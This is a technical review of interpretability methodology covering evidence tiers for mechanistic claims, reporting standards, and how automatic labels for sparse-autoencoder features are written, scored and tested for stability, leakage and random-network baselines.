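A claim must meet every condition of a tier to enter it, and its weakest kind of evidence limits its grade. For example, Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* explains that a patching score of 0.48 is weak causal evidence if random vectors score 0.44. Claims can also move to a lower tier. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* cites work by Miller and colleagues on the name-task circuit, which recovers much of the behaviour when the rest of GPT-2 is set to average values, but less than half when it is set to values from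 other prompts. That difference is enough to change the claim's tier.

Two other verdicts are not part of the ladder. A claim is underdetermined if the evidence fits several mechanisms equally well, and disconfirmed if a prediction fails or the effect turns out to be an artefact of the method.

The stated rule for tier 2 has a weakness. If self-repair hides the effect of ablating a feature, a claim about that feature stays at tier 1, even if patching the feature into another run reliably produces the behaviour. The framework is also inconsistent, because Mechanistic Validity's *How to Write a Verdict Statement* allows tier 2 for a patching score above baseline without any ablation, so two careful people could grade the same claim differently.

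The sample verdict for tier 3 also needs caution because it lists GPT-2's three name-mover heads as necessary under both zero and mean ablation, but mean ablation caused no drop in the Murano rerun. The sample cites no experiment for its figures, so it is best treated as a guide to the format.

Single features fit tier 3 poorly because no SAE feature can produce an answer to a question about a review with the rest of the model ablated. The invented claim about feature 312 could reach tier 2 for wordings A and B. To take the claim further, the researcher would have to show how other components write and read the feature.

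### Assumptions that papers leave out

A claim can have both a bundle and a tier without stating its assumptions. AutoMechInterp's list of file contents, for instance, has no entry for them. The claim about feature 312 could pass every gate without anyone stating the assumptions that the edit changed only that feature and that it left the model in a normal state.

Lin and Liu, whose *Position* paper supplied the previous section's three assumptions behind patching, looked for such statements in ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on its assumptions, although six discussed them in part. The other four did not state them. Five papers used a good score to support a causal claim without explaining why the score would justify it, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu call this "validation metric substitution". One example is treating a patch's effect as proof of the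 pathway the model normally uses.

One person coded these ten papers, which Lin and Liu had picked deliberately, so the counts cannot show how common the problem is. Their larger audit of 30 papers had two coders, but it adds less than it seems to because they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu stress that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders could not have found one without reading past the abstracts. The number of papers counted as substituting a score for an argument was 19 under a strict rule and 26 under a loose one.

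The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, far lower than among the image annotators in the *DifFRACT* study. Lin and Liu argue that this supports their case, because clear disclosures would be easy to recognise. The disagreement could also mean that their categories are vague.

Their proposal does not depend on these counts. Authors would state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and what strategy supports it. They would then list their assumptions in the paper, give a test or a possible contrary finding for each, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. For feature 312, an entry might be: "We assume that later layers read this feature only through its own direction. If ablating the features with the most similar directions has the same effect, the claim applies to the group." Authors who do not want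 to make a causal claim this way can describe their result as an association, which is often what they have shown.

### A common format, and the precedent from biology

Conflicts between papers are hard to resolve when each paper describes its experiments differently. Lan and colleagues cite two contradictory studies, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), of networks that learn group operations, a form of abstract multiplication. Wilson Wu and colleagues reconciled the two studies only in 2025.

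Lan and colleagues propose that every claim specify the components involved, the connections between them, the interventions, and the numerical results of three tests. The tests check whether the proposed circuit preserves the behaviour, whether edits inside it have effects that edits outside it lack, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Authors would report operators, settings, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured schema so an auditor could recompute the statistics.

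One proposal has three layers: written rules that researchers debate and revise, a schema that turns the rules into fields, and programs that check the fields. The proposal leaves the schema to later work, so nobody can fill one in yet. AutoMechInterp, a separate project, already has rough versions of the schema and the checking programs.

One precedent is MIAME ("minimum information about a microarray experiment"), which biologists published in 2001 for experiments that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Like a table of feature activations, such data mean little to a reader who does not know what the experimenters measured and how they processed it. MIAME specifies what researchers must report so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare their experiments, but it does not define a successful result. An equivalent for feature interventions would require researchers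 to report the model revision, the site, the unit of strength and the controls, but would not require a minimum effect.

Lan and colleagues mention MIAME in one sentence and cite no evidence of how it affected microarray research. The comparison makes it plausible, but does not show, that a reporting standard makes a field's findings more reliable.

### The case against checklists

A common worry is that a checklist makes weak work look certified, and Lan and colleagues' own demonstration shows how this could happen. They had a language model check a short account of a name-task circuit against ten requirements, and it marked eight as met. The model checked only what the account contained, so a tick next to "sanity checks" means only that the author mentioned some. The report-only version of MechEvalAgent, which agreed poorly with people, was similarly limited.

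Proponents accept part of this. Lan and colleagues want a passed audit to count as one piece of evidence among many, and Bai and colleagues write that "Passing MechEvalAgent does not guarantee high quality". Lin and Liu expect some authors to paste in standard assumptions, and want reviewers to tell these from real ones. These safeguards depend on careful readers, and a grade such as `single_model_confirmed` makes it easy for readers to stop checking. Authors would be held to account better by requirements that can expose their mistakes, such as registering a prediction in advance or naming a result that would refute the claim.

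The other worry is that standards could fix the field's methods too early. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that starting early makes disagreements visible. They add that general techniques such as patching and steering have outlasted specific tools. This is a good answer for reporting requirements, since researchers who must state their ablation method can still choose any method. It is weaker for rules about which method or threshold to use. If a standard had required mean ablation, researchers would have accepted the name-task circuit at a level that ablation with values from other prompts does not support.

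AutoMechInterp fixes the thresholds within each numbered version of its protocol and announces any change, so authors know the rules in advance and the rules can still improve. However, fixed rules also let authors tune a bundle until it passes. AutoMechInterp's *Standards and Governance* lists hidden tests and contributors from other laboratories as plans to counter this, but a single team still runs the benchmark. None of these projects reports how its accepted claims fared when other groups retested them. Such results would best address the worry about false confidence.

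## How automatic labels are written and scored

Most labelled SAE features have never been used in an intervention experiment, which leaves them on the lowest of Mechanistic Validity's five tiers. Researchers can still test their labels. If "coffee" is a good label for a feature, anyone who knows the label should be able to predict which texts activate the feature. The scorer makes these predictions, and a program compares them with the recorded activations.

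### From GPT-2 neurons to SAE features

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 examples from the 20 that most activated each neuron. Given only the resulting label, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of a text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but according to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the "vast majority" scored poorly. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147.

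Other researchers soon applied the procedure to learned features. The forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* gave GPT-4 five strongly activating fragments per feature, then had GPT-3.5 predict activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones. Cost was an obstacle for large dictionaries. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that applying earlier methods to 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000, and released a pipeline that could process them for $1,300. Paulo and colleagues developed this into delphi, an open-source library for labelling and scoring SAE features.

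### The pipeline step by step

Paulo and colleagues' version has five steps:

1. **Run a corpus.** They ran the model on 10 million tokens of web text, in chunks of 256, and recorded every feature's activations. In the larger Gemma dictionary, 15% of features never fired, so this sample offers nothing to label them from.
2. **Choose examples.** For each feature they picked 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens.
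3. **Prompt the explainer.** Llama 3.1 70B received the marked excerpts, with the activations of the marked tokens listed below each one.
4. **Hold out texts.** They set aside 100 other activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 excerpts on which the feature was inactive.
5. **Score.** A scorer read the label with five shuffled excerpts at a time and answered 1 or 0 for each.

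Recent work keeps these steps but changes the models and the texts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the pipeline in a benchmark that compares SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a Qwen model and a Mistral model write labels and test each other's. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one Gemini model to write labels and to test them by predicting how strongly each text activates the feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects labels from three explainers and computes three scores for each. Some newer systems use agents that run their own experiments before choosing a label.

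| Study | What the explainer sees | What the scorer is tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 activating excerpts | 100 activating, 100 inactive |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 10 of the strongest, 5 sampled by strength | 4 activating, 10 random |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 10 of the strongest, 5 from each quarter of the range | Up to 50 activating, 50 random inactive, 50 inactive on which a similar feature fires |
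| *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* | 10 texts from across the range | 50 texts from across the range |

The choice of examples in step 2 affects the label. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues' explainer wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, when given the strongest examples. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote a wider label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label was right on 74% of test texts and the wide one on 93%.

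The opposite happened with a feature for descriptions of food. The label written from its strongest examples was clear and had 89% accuracy, while the one written from examples across the whole range was a vague remark about prepositions and articles and had 54%. On average, sampling from the whole range works better, but many projects still use only the strongest examples. Tatsat and Shater, for instance, labelled their selected features that way.

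### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

**Simulation** is the score that Bills and colleagues used. If aₜ is the true activation on token t and pₜ the predicted one, the score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the means. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, notes that OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all texts before computing r.

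Suppose a coffee feature has activations 0, 0, 2, 8 on the words "She drank black coffee". A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 gets a correlation of r = 0.97. Correlation ignores scale, so predicting 10 instead of 8 doesn't lower the score. A simulator that puts the 10 on "drank" instead gets −0.44, even though it predicts activation in the right sentence.

**Detection** asks only whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. Its usual summary is balanced accuracy:

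BA = ½ × (share of activating texts marked yes + share of other texts marked no)

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 on this measure whatever the mix of texts, but its plain accuracy depends on the mix. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench reports plain accuracy on its 14 texts. Ten of these are random and will rarely activate the feature, so a judge that always answers "none" scores about 10/14, or 0.71. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the SAEBench pipeline but lists 12 activating texts and two random ones, so a judge that always answers "all" scores about 0.86 there.

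In **fuzzing**, a scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. For the label "coffee", `She drank black <<coffee>>` is correct and `<<She>> drank black coffee` is not. EleutherAI made its wrong items by marking inactive tokens in texts that activate the feature. In Neuronpedia's stored tests, which Chen examined, the wrong items are texts on which the feature does not fire at all. This test is easier because a scorer can reject a text about football without considering which word is marked.

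The same label can score very differently on fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one feature as firing on verbs that link a subject to additional information. This label scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word, but such verbs occur in most sentences, so it didn't help pick out the texts where the feature fired.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with Llama would cost an estimated $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. Detection and fuzzing have become common because they are cheaper.

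Two other scores take less compute. *Embedding* scoring turns the label and each text into vectors and checks whether the activating texts are closer to the label than the inactive ones. *Surprisal* scoring checks whether reading the label helps a language model predict the activating texts more than the inactive ones. Both use AUC, the probability that a random activating text ranks above a random inactive one. In *generation* scoring, a model writes new texts from the label, and the score is the number that activate the feature.

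### Scores that use interventions

None of these scores involves changing the feature. **Intervention scoring**, also from Paulo and colleagues, tests whether a label describes what happens when someone does. The model continues a prompt once normally and once with the feature edited, and a scorer reads both continuations. If z is the label, the score is

S = average of [log p(z | edited continuation) − log p(z | normal continuation)]

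If the scorer gives "coffee" a probability of 0.02 after the normal text and 0.10 after the edited text, that prompt contributes log 5, or 1.61. Very strong edits can make the model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to label, so Paulo and colleagues compare only edits with the same average KL divergence. This score suits output-side labels best.

Bills and colleagues had already proposed a different test, *ablation scoring*, which replaces a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the network's output changes. The score is 1 minus the ratio of that change to the change caused by replacing the activations with their mean. It equals 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if the predictions change the output as much as the mean does. Because the test takes a lot of compute, they mostly relied on correlation.

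### A coffee label on twenty texts

An invented detection test for a feature that fires on coffee as a drink uses ten activating texts from across the activation range and ten other texts chosen at random. Six of the activating texts contain the word "coffee", three mention one each of an espresso, a latte and a cappuccino, and the one with the weakest activation describes a woman refilling her mug. One of the random texts mentions a café.

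With the label "coffee", the scorer correctly classifies nine of the ten activating texts as matching, missing the mug text, and wrongly classifies one of the ten non-activating texts, the café text, as matching. The balanced accuracy is ½ × (9/10 + 9/10) = 0.90.

The label "drinks" is too broad, but it fits all ten activating texts, including the mug text. The scorer again wrongly matches it to the café text, so the label scores ½ × (10/10 + 9/10) = 0.95. The label "the word 'coffee'" is too narrow. It fits only six activating texts and none of the random ones, so it scores ½ × (6/10 + 10/10) = 0.80. The broad label scores higher because no random text mentions tea or beer.

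Two changes to the test alter the ranking. One replaces the activating texts with the ten strongest in the corpus, all of which contain the word "coffee". The other replaces the random texts with ten on which similar features fire: eight about tea, beer and other drinks, one about coffee prices and one about a coffee table.

| Activating texts | Other texts | "Drinks" | "Coffee" | "The word 'coffee'" |
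|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | Random | **0.95** | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Strongest only | Random | 0.95 | 0.95 | **1.00** |
| Whole range | Similar | 0.60 | **0.85** | 0.70 |
| Strongest only | Similar | 0.60 | **0.90** | **0.90** |

Each label has the highest score, or ties for it, in at least one row. Testing on only the strongest texts misses the narrow label's failure on espresso and latte. This risk is greater when the explainer has also seen only the strongest texts, because the test then repeats the bias that produced the label. Testing on random texts misses the broad label's failure on tea. Only the third test reveals both mistakes, and it also suggests a better label, "coffee as a drink", which would exclude the prices and the table.

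Random negatives become less useful as dictionaries grow. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the corpus, so a random text rarely contains even the word a feature responds to. They suggest taking negatives from features with similar directions, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* now does.

### Why rare features favour broad labels

Adding more random texts does not solve the problem. Suppose the coffee feature fires on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a broad label fits all 10 of those texts and 10 of the other 9,990. The label's balanced accuracy is then 0.9995, even though half of the texts it fits do not activate the feature.

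Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how well different scores notice such errors. They began with the correct or best-fitting concept for units in vision and language models. To imitate a label that is too narrow, they randomly removed half of the inputs that the concept covered. To imitate one that is too broad, they added an equal number of random inputs. The table shows how often each score fell noticeably:

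| Score | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

F1 combines recall, the share of activating texts that the label fits, with precision, the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. In the 10,000-text example, F1 would be 0.67, which exposes the problem. The third row of the table is close to Bills and colleagues' simulation score. Its weakness comes from the choice of inputs, since the same correlation passes easily when computed over all inputs.

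Changing the scoring formula to F1 helps little if the texts stay the same. On the first twenty coffee texts, F1 is 0.95 for "drinks" and 0.90 for "coffee", so the broad label still scores higher. Using F1 properly requires a sample in which the feature is about as rare as in ordinary text, or at least one weighted to match.

### FADE's four measures

A low score can also have several causes. As Kim and colleagues point out, the explainer may have missed a pattern, or the feature may fire on a jumble with no pattern to find. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures to separate such cases:

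| Measure | Test | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes texts from the label, and their activations are compared with those of random texts | The label is wrong or too imprecise to produce activating texts |
| Responsiveness | A language model rates whether natural texts contain the concept, and the two groups' activations are compared | Texts with the concept do not activate the feature more than others |
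| Purity | The same ratings show what the strongest activations have in common | The feature also fires strongly on things the label omits |
| Faithfulness | The feature is set to several strengths while the model writes | Changing the feature does not produce the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, |2P − 1|. P is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has a higher activation than the text without it. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that is reliably less active on texts with the concept also scores well, so a high score still leaves the direction to be checked.

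Purity is average precision. With the texts ranked from strongest to weakest activation, each coffee text gets a score, which is the share of texts from the top of the list through that one that are about coffee. Purity is the average of these scores. Suppose a sample has ten coffee texts and 990 others, and the feature fires only on the ten coffee texts and, more strongly, on five texts about chess. Responsiveness is 0.99 because the coffee texts rank above nearly all the others, but purity is only 0.48 because the chess texts are at the top of the list.

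A narrow label can lower purity in the same way. If the label is "the word 'coffee'", the espresso texts count as strong activations without the concept. Clarity would still be high, because texts written from the narrow label would all activate the feature. Low purity therefore shows that the label leaves something out, but someone has to read the texts to learn whether it is a related topic, such as espresso, or an unrelated one, such as chess.

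An example from Puri and colleagues shows why it helps to test a label on both model-written and natural texts. A Gemma feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled only "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity. Its clarity score was low because a model asked to write about belts does not usually produce that expression.

Faithfulness measures the best result from steering. If R₀ is the share of outputs with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max the highest share at any tested strength, then

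faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

A rise from 5% to 24% gives 0.19/0.95 = 0.20. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the best result of a strength sweep. Puri and colleagues do not check whether the steered text is still grammatical, and the measure misses features that suppress a concept.

Neuronpedia's labels for a Gemma dictionary of 16,000 features averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness, 0.60 for purity and 0.17 for faithfulness. Puri and colleagues' own labelling prompt produced better descriptions of when the features fire, raising clarity to 0.57, responsiveness to 0.78 and purity to 0.69, but steering was no more likely to produce the described concept, and faithfulness stayed at 0.17.

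They also looked at labels for Llama neurons that other researchers had chosen for high simulation scores. The top tenth by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity. Choosing neurons by simulation score alone therefore would not exclude those that respond to several unrelated things.

### What the number measures

Except for the intervention-based scores, these scores all measure how well a particular judge can predict activations from the label on a particular set of texts, so they depend on the judge as well as the label. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judges give lower scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 3.1 70B. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that pipeline choices affect scores more than the type of SAE does. Chen showed that simple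 rules are enough to answer some test sets without the label.

In Paulo and colleagues' tests, ordinary labels had a median detection score of 0.74, compared with a baseline of 0.51 for random labels. A balanced accuracy of 0.74 could mean that the judge recognises 98% of activating texts and rejects 50% of the others, or the reverse. The first pattern suggests that the label is too broad and the second that it is too narrow, so the record should include both percentages.

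A label can also predict activations without naming what the feature responds to. If all ten activating coffee texts happened to describe breakfast and none of the others did, "breakfast" would get a perfect score.

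## Whether a high score is evidence for the label

In the invented test on twenty texts, the label "coffee" scored 0.90. This score is weaker evidence for the label if another sample of texts would have given 0.70, or if a judge could have reached 0.90 without reading the label. Even if scores are similar across samples and the judge needs the label to reach them, the network may not have learned the feature, because features of random networks can also score well. Studies from 2025 and 2026 examine all three possibilities.

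### Scores that change with the sample

To measure how stable scores are, van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly and changed one choice at a time. They used SAEs for a small model, Pythia-160M, and a larger one, Apertus-8B, with about 250 features each. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The choices they varied were:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (a large mixed collection similar to the SAEs' training text), the web collection C4, Wikipedia, or code from GitHub
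- **Draw:** a new random sample of activating texts from the same corpus
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- **Wording:** paraphrases of the same label

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's score across repetitions. The ICC ranges from 0, where a feature's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next, to 1, where every feature keeps its score. Van der Ben and colleagues generally call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

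For example, suppose features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and each feature's measured score varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.10. The ICC is then 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0100) = 0.20, and the top features from one draw will mostly be ones that scored high by luck.

The table gives the measured values, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
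|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The negative values arise because σ²_between is estimated by subtraction. They mean that the experiment detected no lasting differences between features.

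Detection is the steadiest score overall and stays stable when the explainer or the wording changes. But a new draw reduces its ICC to 0.18 and 0.07, lower than fuzzing's. Fuzzing scores, however, shift when someone paraphrases the label. The estimate for Pythia is imprecise (0.03 to 0.50), but the low value for Apertus supports the same conclusion, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

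The instability matters most to researchers who use scores to choose features, such as the ten best for a steering experiment. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. Lists chosen by simulation, detection or purity scores on two different draws overlapped about as little as random lists, or less. The overlap for simulation and detection on Apertus was more than 40 times the chance level when only the wording changed.

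Average scores do not show this reshuffling. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora. Comparing the labels does not reveal it either, since labels from different runs remained similar in meaning while their scores changed.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs, because papers often use label scores to argue that one design is more interpretable than another. The design explained little of the variance, at most 11%. That was for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. For simulation on Pythia, the design accounted for less than 7% and the draw for 59%. The ranking of the designs also changed from one score to another. On Pythia, two of them differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

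These results are a stronger argument against choosing single features than against comparing whole dictionaries. In the example above, averaging over 250 features reduces the sampling noise from 0.10 to about 0.006, so a difference of 0.03 between two dictionaries could well be real if one team tested both in the same way. But averaging doesn't remove differences in method between papers. Pythia's mean simulation score, for example, ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 when only the corpus changed.

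Repeating the draw also helps with single features. In the example, averaging four draws raises the ICC from 0.20 to 0.50. Averaging would do little for simulation, whose ICC was near zero.

Some of the corpus effect may be genuine. A feature for code comments should be easier to label from GitHub than from Wikipedia, so a low score on Wikipedia would not indicate a flaw in the method. Van der Ben and colleagues respond by comparing the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The ICC was still poor, and the top ten features by simulation overlapped less than random lists would. They attribute this to sampling noise, which is plausible because changing the corpus also changes the sample, and a new sample is enough to reorder the features.

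They propose a stability check that others can run before they interpret any scores:

1. Repeat the evaluation several times and change one factor, by default the random draw, which is the cheapest to vary.
2. Compute the ICC. If it is below 0.5, treat the scores as unreliable.
3. Compare the lists of top features. If they overlap less than twice as much as random lists, expect a different selection next time.

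Their reporting checklist includes the corpus, the number of activating texts and how the researchers chose them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It leaves out the scorer, which they held fixed. Paulo and colleagues found that different scorers give different scores, so a record should also include the scorer's name and version.

### Tests that give away the answer

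A score can be stable and still be uninformative. If every version of a test leaks the answer in the same way, repeating the test will not reveal the leak. Chen looked for such leaks using rules based only on how the software had built each test item, without using the label or the text.

The main case is Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has twenty texts on which the feature fires and five on which it does not. The software marks some tokens in every text, but it places the marks differently in the two groups:

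- In an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in that text.
- In a non-activating text, it marks n tokens chosen by a random-number generator, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up.

The coffee feature has activations 0, 0, 2 and 8 on "She drank black coffee". The threshold is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so only "coffee" gets a mark. But two tokens are active, and if the other activating texts are similar, n is 2 and every non-activating text gets two marks. Anyone who then answers "no" to texts with two marks and "yes" to the rest will get every item right. In the GPT-2 tests, non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9.

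Chen's count rule does exactly this. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. The rule has one advantage over them, because Chen supplies it with the value of n. Two other rules do without it:

| Who or what answers | Information used | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Label, text and marks | 0.838 | 0.794 |
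| "Yes" unless the text has n marks | Number of marks, and n | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| "Yes" if the text has fewer marks than the test's highest count | Marks in the whole test | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| "Yes" if the marks form one unbroken span | Marks in one text | 0.924 | 0.730 |

Chen found the last two rules after looking at the data, so the rules had to be tested on new data. On 500 new GPT-2 features, with the analysis fixed in advance, the highest-count rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The Gemma results come from only 27 runs for 12 features, which is too few to show whether that rule also beats the language models on Gemma.

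Neuronpedia had stored the language models' answers but not the marks they were judging, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the activations and the public code. A published version of that code then produced the same marks for all 2,030 stored runs and the stored order of the items. This makes the reconstruction convincing, although nobody outside Neuronpedia knows which version the website used, because the record doesn't include it.

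Another omission, leaving out the start marker, nearly spoiled the study's later experiments. When Chen recomputed the activations without the marker, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when the marker was included.

Other public tests leak information about their answers in other ways. Chen built items with the method of EleutherAI's current delphi library. Every non-activating text in them had a mark at index 24, compared with 4.3% of the activating texts, so checking that position alone gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91.3% of the activating ones peak at the middle token. A simulator that always predicts activity only at that token reaches an average correlation of 0.732. SAEBench shows its texts without marks, so a rule about marks can't work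 on it.

OpenAI's tests for GPT-2 XL neurons have a subtler problem. They mix strongly activating texts with random ones, and the score pools all the tokens. A predictor that gives every token in a text that text's true average activation gets a correlation of 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. A simulator could therefore get a correlation of this size by telling strongly activating texts from random ones, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. GPT-4 could not have used this exact predictor, because real simulators don't have access to the true averages.

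The language models may not have used any of these leaks. For the marks, Chen tested this directly by rebuilding the fuzzing items so that non-activating texts had the same patterns of marks as activating ones. The count rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two original scorers, had scored 0.861 in a new run on the old items, and its accuracy changed by only 0.001 on the rebuilt ones, so it had evidently not been counting marks. A published difference of 0.03 between two Gemma dictionaries also stayed about the same.

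The other original scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is no longer available, so this test cannot be repeated with it. Gemini may have used position, since it accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. For Llama, the difference was 3.6 points and not significant.

Chen concludes that a high score on these items is very little evidence for the label, but does not claim that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. For 49 features, simulation scores on the leaky excerpts and on cleaner texts gave similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is only mildly reassuring, because when Chen planted a position leak in half of the features, the test for distorted rankings missed it in all 200 trials.

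The study's best evidence for the labels comes from the cleaner texts, which are 64-token windows of ordinary web text, cut so that the peak can fall anywhere. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 when it was given the real labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. With Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. So the labels carry information about when their features fire. However, shuffling is a lenient comparison, because a random feature's label is usually about something quite different.

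Jev had scored higher, 0.478, on the leaky excerpts. In a controlled comparison, Chen found that shortening the windows from 64 tokens to 17 raised the score by 0.084, while centring them on the peak lowered it by 0.006, so the leak does not explain Jev's higher score.

Chen recommends reporting, next to each score, the best result of any rule that ignores the label. Chen also recommends cutting texts at random positions with the start marker included, giving both groups the same pattern of marks, and stating how much of a simulation score comes from differences within texts. For Jev on the cleaner texts, those differences contributed 0.285 of the 0.331 score.

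Chen would also count a score as evidence for a label only if it beats every such rule and a shuffled label does not. This is stricter than necessary, because a scorer can use a label well and still lose to a rule that exploits a nearly perfect leak, as Llama did. Repairing the items is better because it reduces the rules to chance, so the scorer's result can be judged on its own.

### Random networks

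It is still unclear how much a stable score from a sound test reveals about the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on untrained copies of the same models. Some copies had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and others were the models before their first training step. As a further control, they used a trained model but replaced each token's starting vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred.

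Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 random features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained network scored higher, which fits an earlier result in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

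In the noise control, each word gets a new vector every time it appears, and the labels score poorly. This suggests why labels score so well on random networks. A random network still turns the word "coffee" into similar vectors wherever it appears, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on that word. The label "the word 'coffee'" is then true, and its high score is justified.

Given this result, readers cannot conclude from a high average score that the network has learned the concepts in the labels, though they often do. Some of the structure comes from the text itself. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not show that SAEs miss what trained networks learn. They tested one family of models with one explainer, and two sets of features can have the same average score but be very different in kind.

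The features of trained and random networks did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "coffee" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different words has 3 bits. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract properties. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

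Entropy is only a rough sign of abstraction, as they acknowledge. It was also high in the noise control, whose features followed no pattern that a label could capture. High entropy therefore suggests abstraction only when the feature's label also scores well.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

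- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction is random and never changes. The encoder still learns when the feature should fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that makes each feature fire is random. Training can adjust only the threshold for firing and the feature's direction in the decoder.

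The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on labels and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not sufficient evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features.

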